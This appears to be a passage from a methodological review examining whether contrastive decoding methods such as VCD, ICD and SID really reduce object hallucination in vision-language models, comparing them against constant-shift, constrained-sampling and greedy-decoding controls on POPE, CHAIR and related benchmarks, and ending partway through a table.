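A weakness of the comparisons above is that the controls and the methods push by different amounts. Bendre and colleagues dealt with this in July 2026 by taking LLaVA-1.5-7B's normal margins on all 9,000 questions of POPE's three COCO versions, adding one constant $b$ to every margin, and recording the accuracy for values of $b$ from −6 to 6. Setting $b = 0$ gives ordinary greedy decoding.

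They then picked two kinds of constant. One is the value that gives the highest accuracy. The other is the average amount by which the method (VCD, ICD or SID) shifts the margin across the 9,000 questions.

| Method | Accuracy as run | Own average shift | Accuracy with that shift as a constant | Yes-rate, greedy to method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 85.04% | +1.23 | 86.48% | 41.2% to 48.2% |
| SID | 85.89% | +0.63 | 86.43% | 41.3% to 44.3% |
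| ICD | 85.04% | −0.25 | 84.93% | 41.3% to 40.0% |

Greedy decoding scored 85.49%, and the best constant, +0.84, scored 86.86%. That constant corresponds to a $\tau$ of about 0.4. Its score is close to the 86.8% that the $\tau$ rule averaged over the three COCO versions in the earlier experiment.

The best constant has an unfair advantage, though. Bendre and colleagues chose it by testing many values against the correct answers to the same questions they then scored it on, while VCD ran at its usual strength. A single number fitted to 9,000 questions probably doesn't overfit much. But it is tuned to how this model answers questions about these photographs, and the GQA results show how badly a similar constant can do elsewhere.

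The method's own average shift is a fairer control because calculating it requires no correct answers. It keeps the average push and removes only the differences between questions. Any correction specific to hallucination would have to come from those differences, so if they helped, removing them should lower accuracy. Removing them instead raised VCD's accuracy by 1.44 points, or about 130 questions, and SID's by about 49 questions. Only ICD did better with its differences intact, by about 10 questions, and it still scored below greedy decoding. ICD also pushes towards "No" on a test where the model already answers "No" too often, so its average push would be expected to lower accuracy.

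This doesn't prove that the differences between questions carry no information, because a weak useful signal could be lost in larger, useless variation. Matching the average shift also doesn't guarantee the same yes-rate, since very large shifts on questions the model was already sure about can dominate the average. A stricter version would choose the constant that reproduces the method's yes-rate, which can also be done without knowing the correct answers. The data from Yin and colleagues come close to this comparison. Averaged over the three COCO versions, the $\tau$ rule had a yes-rate of 46.9% and VCD had 49.4%, and the rule was 1.3 points more accurate.

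The sweep covers one model and one image collection. Small differences between the contrastive methods also seem unreliable. On the same model and benchmark, VCD did better than SID in tests by Yin and colleagues but worse in tests by Bendre and colleagues.

### Pushing towards "No"

If a method suppresses "Yes", the control must suppress it too. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, tried nine corrections with LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial version of POPE. Most estimate how certain the model should be, as a number $c$ between 0 and 1, and lower the score of "Yes" by $\beta(1-c)$, where $\beta$ here sets the strength of the suppression. Some take $c$ from CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a text matches an image. Another takes it from how evenly the model spreads its probability over next tokens. One of the nine is a control that lowers the score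 of "Yes" by the same amount every time.

The control raised precision from 86.6% to 92.2% but lowered recall from 78.3% to 72.5%, so F1 fell from 82.2 to 81.1. None of the other eight corrections beat the unmodified model on F1 either. The best of them reached 81.7.

The most informative comparison is between the uniform control and a CLIP correction of nearly the same strength, which had a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 71.9%. In counts, the CLIP correction found about 8 fewer present objects than the control and made about 8 fewer false claims. Both gave the same number of right answers, so using CLIP to judge which pictures matched the question did not change the total.

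The conclusion that all nine corrections failed depends on using F1, which favours models that answer "Yes" more often. The corrected models' precision and recall imply accuracies between 83.0% and 83.4%, compared with 83.1% for the unmodified model. The corrections therefore changed the balance between wrong "Yes" and wrong "No" answers but left the total number of errors almost unchanged.

Jayakumar and Thilak also examined why the signals helped so little. CLIP's match score averaged 0.151 when the model's "Yes" was correct and 0.138 when it was wrong, a real but small difference. They suggest that CLIP learned the same associations that the adversarial questions exploit, such as skis in a scene with a snowboard. Attention to the image was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, contrary to the common assumption that a model hallucinates because it attends too little to the image.

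Their list also includes a variant of VCD that adds noise to the image after the model has encoded it. This variant lowered the hit rate, whereas VCD raised it in the experiments by Yin and colleagues, so a control that favours "Yes" would be wrong for the variant.

### Does rebalancing count as an improvement?

Yin and colleagues argue that a method which merely rebalances answers creates only an illusion of progress. A reasonable objection is that rebalancing can give users more correct answers. It does so when "Yes" and "No" are correct equally often but the model says "Yes" three times out of four. One can also argue that a tendency to say "Yes" whatever the picture shows is itself a language prior, and many of these methods are meant to remove language priors.

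*CAST* treats the tendency to say "Yes" as the main form of object hallucination, and cites a drop in false "Yes" answers as further evidence for its method. On POPE's random version, false "Yes" answers fell from 197 to 83, while missed objects rose from 160 to 210.

Liu and colleagues go further and make balance a score of its own. They call the distance between the yes-rate and 50% the yes-ratio gap, and count a smaller gap as a success. Their method, energy-guided decoding, reads out a prediction at every layer of the model and calculates an "energy" from that layer's scores:

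$$E = -\log \sum_y e^{z(y)}$$

It then answers from the layer with the lowest energy, usually the second to last. Across three models and nine POPE versions, this raised accuracy by an average of 4.8 points over greedy decoding and reduced the gap by 8.8 points.

With LLaVA-1.5 on GQA-adversarial, the method raised accuracy from 69.4% to 79.6%. Greedy decoding had a yes-rate of 76.6% there, so there was a large bias to correct. On COCO-random, the model's answers were already almost perfectly balanced between "Yes" and "No", and the method shifted them towards "No". The imbalance grew from 0.4 to 9.3 points, and accuracy fell from 89.4% to 87.5%.

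In both cases, adding a constant, which only moves the threshold, would produce the observed change in hits and false alarms if the margins of absent objects were about 0.77 to 0.79 times as spread out as those of present ones. That is close to the ratio of 0.75 estimated for LLaVA from the $\tau$ rule. So energy-guided decoding may do little more than push answers towards "No" on POPE, though only a run with a matched constant could settle this.

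The case for rebalancing also depends on how often the true answer is "Yes". If a push changes the hit rate by $\Delta H$ and the false-alarm rate by $\Delta F$, accuracy stays the same when the share of present objects is

$$\pi^* = \frac{\Delta F}{\Delta H + \Delta F}$$

A push towards "Yes" helps above this share, and a push towards "No" helps below it. The table applies the formula to the published results for LLaVA-1.5, assuming the two rates stay the same when the share changes.

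| Method | POPE version | Hit rate, before and after | False-alarm rate, before and after | More accurate than greedy if objects are present in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau$ rule | COCO-random | 76.3%, 83.8% | 2.1%, 4.6% | more than 25% of questions |
| $\tau$ rule | COCO-adversarial | 76.2%, 83.7% | 9.0%, 16.5% | more than 50% |
| $\tau$ rule | GQA-adversarial | 84.9%, 92.3% | 23.1%, 39.5% | more than 69% |
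| Energy-guided | GQA-adversarial | 96.0%, 87.7% | 57.1%, 28.5% | fewer than 78% |
| Energy-guided | COCO-random | 89.0%, 78.2% | 10.3%, 3.2% | fewer than 40% |

The gain from energy-guided decoding on GQA-adversarial holds under most changes in the share of questions whose correct answer is yes. Other gains depend more on that share. Suppose we ask a model about each of the 80 MSCOCO object types to inventory a photograph that contains four of them. At the rates Yin and colleagues measured on COCO-random, greedy decoding would list about 3.1 of the four present objects and 1.6 absent ones. The $\tau$ rule would list about 3.4 present and 3.5 absent objects, and VCD about 3.4 and 5.9. Both methods are more accurate than greedy decoding on the balanced benchmark, but most people would prefer the inventory from greedy decoding.

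Even POPE is probably less balanced than its design suggests. After Neuhaus and Hein corrected the labels and removed ambiguous questions, about 43% of the remaining questions had the answer "Yes", so a perfect model would have a yes-ratio gap of about 7 points. On the corrected labels, the open model InternVL2.5-8B had a yes-rate of 49.8% and an accuracy of 91.6%, while the larger InternVL2.5-78B had a yes-rate of 42.6% and an accuracy of 94.9%. Ranking the two by their gaps would put the less accurate model first. Neuhaus and Hein didn't test LLaVA-1.5, but some of its apparent bias towards "No" on COCO may be correct answers to mislabelled questions.

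The defence of rebalancing is sound when the share of "Yes" answers in actual use is known and the method moves the model in the right direction. But it does little to justify the method, because adding a constant can also move the threshold and takes only one addition, while VCD needs a second run of the model. The direction also matters if the aim is to reduce hallucination, since only a push towards "No" reduces false claims.

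Reporting accuracy separately for "Yes" and "No" questions makes a push towards one answer visible. *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (2026) does this for a method that adjusts a model's prior expectations. One of its test sets had 218 questions with the answer "No" and only 12 with the answer "Yes". With the Qwen model, accuracy rose by 26.1 points on the "No" questions and fell by 16.7 points, or two questions, on the "Yes" questions. Overall accuracy would have shown only a large gain.

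The paper therefore added a test that gives the model an ordinary and an unusual claim about the same picture, in both orders. On the set where the unusual claim is correct, accuracy rose by 37.8 points with the ordinary claim first and by 4.3 points with the unusual claim first. A fixed preference for the first or second position would have helped in one order and hurt in the other, so it can't explain the whole gain, but the large difference between the two orders suggests that it explains a good part.

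## Does the method beat a baseline that samples less randomly?

Leng and colleagues compared VCD, which samples from modified probabilities, with plain sampling. But VCD also discards unlikely answers before sampling. If that alone raises the score, part of the reported gain does not come from the contrast.

### Why sampling costs accuracy

Under greedy decoding, a model answers a yes/no question correctly whenever it gives the right answer more than half of the probability. Under sampling, its chance of being correct is the probability it gives to the right answer. Over $N$ questions, its expected accuracy is therefore the average of those probabilities:

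$$\text{expected accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(\text{right answer})$$

On the cell-phone question, where LLaVA gave the correct "No" a probability of 91.2%, greedy decoding scores 1 and sampling scores 0.912 on average. Sampling does better on questions where the model favors the wrong answer. If the right answer has a probability of 30%, sampling scores 0.3 on average and greedy decoding scores 0.

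Sampling usually loses overall because models are right more often than wrong when they are confident. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability $q$, and that answer is correct in a share $q$ of such cases. Greedy decoding then has an accuracy of $q$, and sampling has an accuracy of $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. The difference is

$$q - q^2 - (1-q)^2 = (1-q)(2q-1)$$

which is never negative when $q$ is at least one half. Sampling costs 12.5 points at $q = 0.75$, 8 points at 0.9 and only 1 point at 0.99. In tests on the three COCO versions of POPE by Yin and colleagues, it cost LLaVA-1.5-7B about 3.4 points and QwenVL between 0.8 and 1.7.

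### Which answers does the constraint remove?

If the less likely answer has probability $p$ and the other has $1-p$, the plausibility constraint removes it when

$$p < \beta(1-p), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p < \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}$$

At the usual $\beta = 0.1$, the cut-off is 1/11, or about 9.1%. "Yes" had a probability of 8.8% on the cell-phone question, so sampling always gives the correct "No", as greedy decoding would.

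The constraint removes the less likely answer whenever the margin is further from zero than $\log(1/\beta)$, which is about 2.3. Bendre and colleagues found a median margin of 3.16 among LLaVA's "Yes" answers on COCO, so the constraint would make more than half of them deterministic. It has no effect at smaller margins, so if a wrong answer has a probability of 20%, the model still gives it one time in five.

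VCD reduces randomness in another way. At $\alpha = 1$, its formula doubles the normal run's margin between two answers, then subtracts the weakened run's margin. If the weakened run favours neither answer, an answer with a probability of 20% falls to 5.9%.

### Greedy decoding and the constraint alone

Two controls test for these effects. One uses greedy decoding both with and without the method. The constraint never removes the most likely answer, so it doesn't change ordinary greedy decoding, and any difference between the two runs must come from the contrast.

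The other control keeps sampling and applies the constraint to the normal run, but leaves out the weakened run. Any improvement over plain sampling therefore comes from the constraint alone. This control is somewhat too weak because it doesn't double the margin as VCD does. A closer match would also halve the temperature, which neither Yin and colleagues nor Bendre and colleagues did.

Leng and colleagues had already run the greedy comparison in their paper's supplement, where they tested LLaVA-1.5 on COCO-random with several decoding methods. Top-k sampling draws only from the $k$ most likely tokens (here 50), and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$ (here 0.9).

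| How the model chooses | Accuracy without VCD | Accuracy with VCD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, temperature 1.5 | 79.28% | 86.97% | 7.69 |
| Top-k | 83.04% | 87.49% | 4.45 |
| Plain sampling | 83.29% | 87.73% | 4.44 |
| Top-p | 84.91% | 87.82% | 2.91 |
| Top-k, temperature 0.7 | 85.17% | 87.94% | 2.77 |
| Greedy | 87.10% | 88.49% | 1.39 |

Accuracy varies across the table by almost eight points without VCD but by only 1.5 with it, so the size of the gain depends mainly on how random the baseline is. Leng and colleagues concluded that VCD helps whichever decoding strategy one uses, which is true in this table. But the gain that remains under greedy decoding comes with a drop in precision from 97.3% to 91.8%, as one would expect from a shift towards "Yes". Yin and colleagues found that VCD lowered accuracy under greedy decoding on COCO-adversarial.

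### Does the constraint explain nearly all of the gain?

Yin and colleagues claim that the constraint accounts for nearly all the gains of contrastive decoding under sampling. The table shows their accuracies for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first three columns of results use sampling.

| Collection | POPE version | Plain sampling | Constraint alone | VCD | Greedy, no VCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Random | 83.6 | 85.4 | 87.8 | 87.1 |
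| COCO | Popular | 82.4 | 84.1 | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| COCO | Adversarial | 80.2 | 81.8 | 81.1 | 83.6 |
| A-OKVQA | Random | 84.6 | 86.5 | 85.9 | 88.6 |
| A-OKVQA | Popular | 80.3 | 82.2 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| A-OKVQA | Adversarial | 74.8 | 76.1 | 74.8 | 78.8 |
| GQA | Random | 83.8 | 85.4 | 86.6 | 89.4 |
| GQA | Popular | 77.3 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 84.0 |
| GQA | Adversarial | 75.1 | 76.3 | 76.4 | 80.9 |

Averaged over the nine versions, VCD gains 1.8 points over plain sampling and the constraint alone gains 1.6, so the claim holds on average but not for every version. On COCO-random, the constraint provides 1.8 of VCD's 4.2 points, less than half. On GQA-popular and GQA-adversarial it provides over 90%, and on all three A-OKVQA versions it gains more than VCD. With the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, the constraint provides a little under two thirds of the average gain.

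The yes-rate helps to explain the remainder on COCO-random. It was 39.8% under both plain sampling and the constraint alone, and 46.4% with VCD. From these figures one can calculate that the constraint raised the hit rate from 73.4% to 75.2% and lowered the false-alarm rate from 6.2% to 4.4%, as expected when a model makes fewer random errors. Compared with the constraint alone, VCD raised the hit rate by another 9 points but also raised the false-alarm rate by 4.2 points, a shift towards "Yes" on a test where LLaVA answers "Yes" too rarely.

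The sensitivity measure $d'$ fits this account. It is 2.16 for plain sampling, 2.39 for the constraint alone and 2.37 for VCD. Someone who compared VCD only with plain sampling might mistake the clear rise in $d'$ for better recognition, but the constraint alone produces about the same rise without a second run of the model.

Leng and colleagues reported their largest F1 gain, 7.4 points, for Qwen-VL on GQA-popular, where accuracy rose from 76.0% to 81.8%. When Yin and colleagues tested QwenVL-Chat-7B on GQA-popular, accuracy was 76.8% with plain sampling, 78.1% with the constraint alone and 78.2% with VCD. The constraint therefore provided almost all of the accuracy gain in the second test, but that gain was only about a quarter of the one in the first.

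Yin and colleagues put the benefit of the constraint on GQA at about 2.5%, but their figures show 1.2 to 1.6 points. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, ICD and the constraint alone have identical accuracy, F1 and yes-rate on all six COCO and A-OKVQA versions. ICD's contrast is weak, so it may not have changed any answers, but the matches could also be a mistake in the tables.

Yin and colleagues also say that the constraint makes sampling approximate greedy search. At $\beta = 0.1$, it closes only about half of the accuracy gap between plain sampling and greedy decoding on COCO, and between a fifth and just under a third of the gap on GQA. Greedy decoding beats every sampled run in the table except VCD on COCO-random, and it ties with VCD on COCO-popular.

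### What happens without the constraint?

Another control is to remove the constraint but keep the contrast, as Huo and colleagues did with LLaVA-1.5-7B under sampling. Lower is better in the CHAIR$_s$ column.

| Run | COCO-random accuracy | COCO-adversarial accuracy | CHAIR$_s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 84.9 | 78.7 | 51.3 |
| VCD | 87.7 | 80.9 | 48.0 |
| VCD without the constraint | 83.3 | 76.2 | 51.9 |
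| ICD | 86.9 | 79.1 | 48.7 |
| ICD without the constraint | 82.7 | 75.4 | 52.2 |
| SID | 88.8 | 82.6 | 45.0 |
| SID without the constraint | 87.2 | 82.2 | 46.5 |

VCD and ICD do worse than plain sampling without the constraint, so they need it to beat sampling. Their contrast may still help when the constraint is present, because the constraint was meant to protect the output from the side effects of subtraction. SID keeps most of its lead without the constraint, which is the best evidence in these experiments that a contrast can improve results beyond what the constraint does.

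Leng and colleagues' test of VCD on MME supports the same conclusion. With no constraint, VCD's perception score was 1,299, compared with 1,279 for plain sampling, and each figure varied by almost 40 points between runs. With the constraint, VCD's score rose to 1,341 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 1,474 at $\beta = 0.5$. They took the rise as evidence that the constraint is critical to reducing hallucinations. But greedy decoding without contrast scored 1,475 in tests by Yin and colleagues.

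### Captions and open-ended answers

The argument about expected accuracy applies directly only to questions with a fixed set of answers. To write a caption, the model samples a hundred or more tokens in a row, and each one may introduce a wrong object that later words build on. Yin and colleagues ran both controls on CHAIR, NoCaps (captions of images with unfamiliar objects) and LLaVA-Bench (60 open questions about 24 images). Higher is better in every column except CHAIR.

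| Run | MME perception | CHAIR$_s$ | NoCaps | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1,282 | 23.2 | 81.4 | 64.3 |
| Constraint alone | 1,392 | 22.4 | 83.1 | 65.3 |
| VCD, sampled | 1,362 | 25.8 | 80.9 | 64.2 |
| SID, sampled | 1,365 | 25.2 | 81.2 | 64.5 |
| Greedy | 1,475 | 21.6 | 83.8 | 65.7 |
| VCD, greedy | 1,390 | 25.4 | 81.2 | 64.6 |
| SID, greedy | 1,396 | 24.9 | 81.9 | 64.9 |

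With sampling, the constraint alone beats both contrastive methods, VCD and SID, on all four measures. Plain greedy decoding beats every other setup. VCD and SID do worse than plain sampling on CHAIR even though both include the constraint, so the contrast seems to add hallucinations in that test.

Bendre and colleagues repeated the caption test with LLaVA-1.5-7B and two newer open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Each model described 500 photographs in detail. The table shows CHAIR$_s$.

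| Run | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |
| Constraint alone, $\beta = 0.1$ | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| SID, $\beta = 0.2$ | 51.5 | 27.8 | 33.0 |
| SID, $\beta = 0.1$ | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| VCD, $\beta = 0.2$ | 56.2 | 25.1 | 33.1 |
| VCD, $\beta = 0.1$ | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |

No contrastive method matches greedy decoding on CHAIR$_s$ or CHAIR$_i$ for any of the three models. On Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, the constraint alone provides over 90% of greedy decoding's improvement in CHAIR$_s$, and adding VCD's contrast removes most or all of that improvement. On Qwen2.5-VL, VCD produced about 26 more captions with a hallucination than the constraint alone did.

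LLaVA is a partial exception, because SID scored 1.6 points (eight captions) lower than the constraint alone. With 500 photographs, each CHAIR$_s$ score has a standard error of about two points, so this difference could be chance, as could greedy decoding's small lead over SID. VCD's result at $\beta = 0.1$ is more informative, because VCD did not improve on plain sampling, while the constraint alone lowered the score by four points.

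### Does constrained sampling resemble greedy decoding?

Bendre and colleagues attribute the benefit of the constraint to the text becoming more like greedy output. They tested this on the 60 LLaVA-Bench questions by comparing the words of two answers. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of distinct tokens in the two answers, their overlap is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is 1 when the answers use exactly the same tokens and 0 when they share none. For LLaVA, they compared constrained samples with the greedy answer and with a separate plain sample:

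| $\beta$ | Overlap with greedy | Overlap with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.339 | 0.279 |
| 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.314 |
| 0.4 | 0.455 | 0.333 |
| 0.8 | 0.583 | 0.342 |
| 1.0 | 0.968 | 0.351 |

The overlap with greedy output rises steadily on the other two models as well. At $\beta = 1$ only the most likely token should survive, so the overlap should be exactly 1, but it was 0.779 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.733 on InternVL3. Bendre and colleagues explain that two tokens can be almost tied, and that one different choice early in an answer changes everything after it.

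They also stress that at the usual $\beta = 0.1$, constrained answers are already closer to greedy decoding than to plain sampling. This is weak evidence, because the same is true at $\beta = 0$, where the constraint does nothing. A plain sample resembles the greedy answer more than it resembles another plain sample, presumably because two samples depart from the most likely wording in different ways. Raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.1 increases similarity to greedy decoding from 0.339 to 0.405, about a tenth of the way to the value at $\beta = 1$.

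On Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, the constraint brought the hallucination score close to that of greedy decoding, while the wording stayed quite different. This is probably because many sampled hallucinations come from the tail of improbable tokens, which even a small $\beta$ cuts off while still letting the model choose among several reasonable words. If so, constrained sampling can achieve most of greedy decoding's reduction in hallucination, at least on these two models.

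### The disagreement over SID

Huo and colleagues reported that SID beat greedy decoding. With greedy decoding in both runs, SID lowered LLaVA's CHAIR$_s$ from 49.6 to 44.2 and raised accuracy on COCO-adversarial from 79.3% to 83.3%. Yin and colleagues found that SID did worse on both tests, raising CHAIR$_s$ from 21.6 to 24.9 and lowering accuracy from 83.6% to 82.3%.

The four-point gain that Huo and colleagues report for SID on the adversarial COCO version of POPE is doubtful. Accuracy and F1 together determine the hit rate, which should be about the same in every COCO version because the "Yes" questions are the same. For ordinary greedy decoding, their scores imply hit rates of 87% on the random version and 88% on the adversarial one. For SID they imply 91% and 79%, which can't both be right if the questions and settings were the same.

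The caption results are harder to dismiss. Huo and colleagues found that SID lowered CHAIR$_s$ by 6.3 points compared with plain sampling, and Bendre and colleagues found a similar drop of 5.6. But they disagree on how much worse plain sampling is than greedy decoding. The gap was 1.7 points in one experiment and 7.4 in the other, though the greedy scores were almost identical at 49.6 and 50.0. Whether sampled SID beats greedy decoding depends on the size of this gap, and it is unclear why the two experiments differ.

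### Methods that improve on greedy decoding

Some newer methods beat such a baseline by a wide margin. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) proposes adjusting the model's attention on top of greedy decoding. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this reduced CHAIR$_s$ from 47.9 to 24.2 and CHAIR$_i$ from 13.6 to 5.9. Less random sampling can't explain these drops because the baseline was also greedy, but other side effects could.

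*Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares its method with an unmodified model under several decoding strategies. On four MME tasks about objects and their attributes, the total score rose from 605 to 660 under greedy decoding and from 612 to 629 under sampling. If the method worked by reducing randomness, the gain should have been smaller under greedy decoding. The sampling was already narrow, with a temperature of 0.5 and top-p of 0.7, which may be why the unmodified model scored no lower under sampling than under greedy decoding.

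### When is sampling a fair baseline?

Huo and colleagues defend sampling as a baseline because most image models use it by default to make conversation more varied. A method that improves sampled output therefore improves what people see. This is a reasonable argument for reporting results under sampling, but variety has no value on a yes/no question, and anyone who wants a more accurate answer can switch to greedy decoding.

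The case for sampling is stronger when people want several different stories or captions from the same prompt, because greedy decoding would return the same text each time. The plausibility constraint comes from work on open-ended writing, although Li and colleagues used beam search there rather than sampling. Beam search extends several promising versions of a text in parallel and keeps those with the highest scores.

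For open-ended writing, a fair control would be ordinary sampling with a constraint or temperature chosen to give the same variety as the method. One could measure variety by generating several answers to each prompt and calculating how much they overlap. The overlap scores from Bendre and colleagues don't measure this, because they compare constrained answers only with greedy and unconstrained ones, not with each other. If a method still produced fewer hallucinations at equal variety, reduced randomness would be a much less likely explanation.

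## Does the correction act on hallucinated answers more than on correct ones?

The correction in contrastive decoding is meant to be selective, lowering the scores of hallucinated content and leaving correct content alone. Benchmark scores give only indirect evidence of selectivity, but researchers can measure the correction directly for every answer, as Bendre and colleagues did for VCD, ICD and SID.

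### How the test works

Suppose a model gives two "Yes" answers, each with a margin of 1. One is about a phone that is in the picture and the other is about a bench that isn't. If the contrast works as intended, the weakened run has a larger margin for the bench, 2.5, and a smaller one for the phone, 0.5. The correction is the normal margin minus the weakened one, so it is −1.5 for the bench and +0.5 for the phone. At $\alpha = 1$, the new margins are −0.5 for the bench and 1.5 for the phone, so the model's answer changes to "No" for the bench and stays "Yes" for the phone.

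Bendre and colleagues calculated this correction for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the 9,000 POPE questions about COCO photographs. They also calculated it inside the model with the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final output step to its internal state at an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer there. With $m_\ell$ and $m'_\ell$ for the margins of the normal and weakened runs at layer $\ell$, the correction is

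$$\Delta_\ell = m_\ell - m'_\ell$$

They kept only the questions that the normal run answered "Yes". Of these answers, 3,453 were correct and 257 were hallucinated (261 in the runs for ICD and SID). The measure of selectivity is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a stronger push towards "No" than a randomly chosen correct one. This is an area under an ROC curve, so 0.5 means that the correction is unrelated to hallucination. These are the results at the output layer:

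| Method | Selectivity (95% interval) | Mean correction, hallucinated | Mean correction, correct | Hallucinated answers pushed towards "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 (0.49 to 0.55) | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 (0.60 to 0.67) | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 (0.66 to 0.72) | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD does not clearly act on hallucinated answers more than on correct ones. It relies on the noisy image making the model favour "Yes" more than the clean image does, but on 248 of the 257 hallucinated answers, the noisy image made the model favour "Yes" less.

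The readings from earlier layers add little. VCD's average correction on hallucinated answers stays near zero up to layer 12, peaks at +17.9 at layer 19 and falls back to +3.3 at the output. By layer 8, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state could already detect whether the object was present, with an area under the curve of 0.958. Bendre and colleagues concede that this delay isn't decisive, because a late correction can still draw on earlier information. Contrastive decoding also subtracts only the final scores, so the model never applies the corrections calculated at earlier layers.

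### Why does so little information survive the subtraction?

Bendre and colleagues attribute the weak selectivity to cancellation. Subtracting one run from the other removes any signal about an object that is equally strong in both. The weakened runs still contained a good deal of this signal. The area under the curve for telling present from absent objects was 0.940 in ICD's weakened run, 0.799 in SID's and 0.777 in VCD's.

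This explanation fits ICD, whose weakened run still receives the intact picture, but it fits VCD poorly. VCD's weakened run loses the most information about the object, so the subtraction should preserve the most, yet VCD is the least selective of the three methods. Perhaps the noise also shifts the margins for many reasons unrelated to the object, and this variation obscures the object information that remains.

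### Are SID and ICD selective?

SID's area of 0.691 is well above chance. SID pushes both groups towards "Yes", but it pushes the hallucinated answers less, by 1.5 on average, and that gap could in principle improve the ranking. Bendre and colleagues discount the result because both groups move towards "Yes", but the direction of the average push only affects the threshold. Subtracting 2 from every correction would keep the same gap and leave an average of −0.39 on hallucinated answers and +1.11 on correct ones.

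A better reason for doubt is that the correction can score above 0.5 without changing the ranking of the answers. This would happen if the weakened run gave every question the same margin, because hallucinated "Yes" answers tend to have smaller normal margins than correct ones. A stricter test would compare hallucinated and correct answers that have the same normal margin.

The published averages suggest that something like this happens. SID's mean correction is +0.63 over all 9,000 questions but about +3.0 over the "Yes" answers, so it must be about −1.0 over the "No" answers. The same calculation for VCD gives about +3.6 on "Yes" answers and −0.4 on "No" answers. Both methods therefore partly enlarge whichever margin the model already had. This may also help explain the 96.5% for VCD. Selecting questions with a positive normal margin favours those where the margin happened to be high, and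 a weakened run that was merely less certain would have lower margins on most of them.

ICD pushes about three quarters of the hallucinated answers in the right direction, but its corrections are very small. The gap between the groups is 0.11, while the median margin of the "Yes" answers is 3.16, so very few answers can change. Bendre and colleagues kept $\alpha$ at 1 throughout. They correctly point out that a larger $\alpha$ would only magnify VCD's push in the wrong direction, but this argument doesn't apply to ICD.

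They also argue that the relationship is too weak to be useful because hallucination explains under 3% of the variance in any method's correction. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, since only 7% of the sampled answers were hallucinated. If the corrections in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an area under the ROC curve of 0.691 would correspond to about 3% of the variance, and even an area of 0.889 would correspond to only 16%.

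### Could the test have missed a real effect?

An area near 0.5 could mean that VCD isn't selective or that the test isn't sensitive enough to detect selectivity. Bendre and colleagues ran two checks to tell these apart.

One check replaces the method's correction with one that is selective by design. They trained a classifier to estimate from the model's internal state the probability $p_+$ that the object is present, and used

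$$\Delta_{\text{oracle}} = -(1 - p_+)$$

as an "oracle" correction, which pushes hardest towards "No" when the object is probably absent. It scored 0.885 on the VCD data and 0.889 on the data for the other two. The test can therefore detect selectivity, and the model's internal state contains information that a better correction could use.

The oracle's score may be somewhat too high. POPE repeats its "Yes" questions in all three versions, and 3,453 is exactly three times 1,151, so each correct answer probably appears three times. The researchers tested the classifier on held-out questions, but unless they kept identical copies together, it will have trained on copies of many of them. The confidence intervals in the table don't have this problem, because they come from resampling whole photographs.

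The other check measures the smallest effect the test could detect. The researchers added a selective component to each method's correction and increased it until the area rose above the method's confidence interval. For VCD this took 0.15 log-odds, about one twenty-fourth of the average size of its correction. The test would have detected any further selectivity of that size, and a much smaller effect would hardly matter next to a median margin of 3.16. The limits for SID and ICD were 0.17 and 0.02, but these are of little use for judging whether the test missed an effect, since it found one for both methods.

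Wrong labels may make the corrections look less selective than they are. At the error rate that Neuhaus and Hein found, about 77 of the 4,500 "No" labels here would be wrong. LLaVA would correctly answer "Yes" to most of these, so perhaps a fifth of the 257 answers counted as hallucinations are correct. Such errors pull every area towards 0.5, including the oracle's. Correcting for them might raise SID's area to about 0.74 but would barely change VCD's.

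A larger gap is that the test covers only "Yes" answers. LLaVA wrongly answered "No" for 1,047 present objects, four times as often as it wrongly answered "Yes" for absent ones, and VCD's gains on POPE come from finding more of the present objects. A method could be useless against hallucinated answers and still selectively recover missed objects. One could test this by ranking the "No" answers and checking whether the push towards "Yes" is stronger where the object is present. The constant sweep partly fills the gap, since it covered all 9,000 questions and VCD and SID did worse than their own average push. But both analyses used one model and one image collection.

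### Object words in captions

Bendre and colleagues looked at individual words because a caption has no single margin. At each step they took the ten highest-scoring candidates and kept those that name an object on CHAIR's list. They used the image's annotations to label each word real or hallucinated, and counted it as amplified if it scored higher in the normal run than in the weakened run. The table gives the share of words amplified, both for the words that appeared in the captions and for all candidates in the top ten.

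| Model | Method | In captions: real | In captions: hallucinated | Top ten: real | Top ten: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | VCD | 61.1% | 66.5% | 53.3% | 49.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | SID | 60.8% | 51.1% | 58.7% | 38.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | ICD | 59.9% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | VCD | 37.5% | 51.1% | 37.6% | 39.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | SID | 70.5% | 61.3% | 58.2% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | ICD | 55.1% | 53.9% | 49.9% | 49.8% |
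| InternVL3 | VCD | 54.7% | 68.3% | 45.0% | 45.9% |
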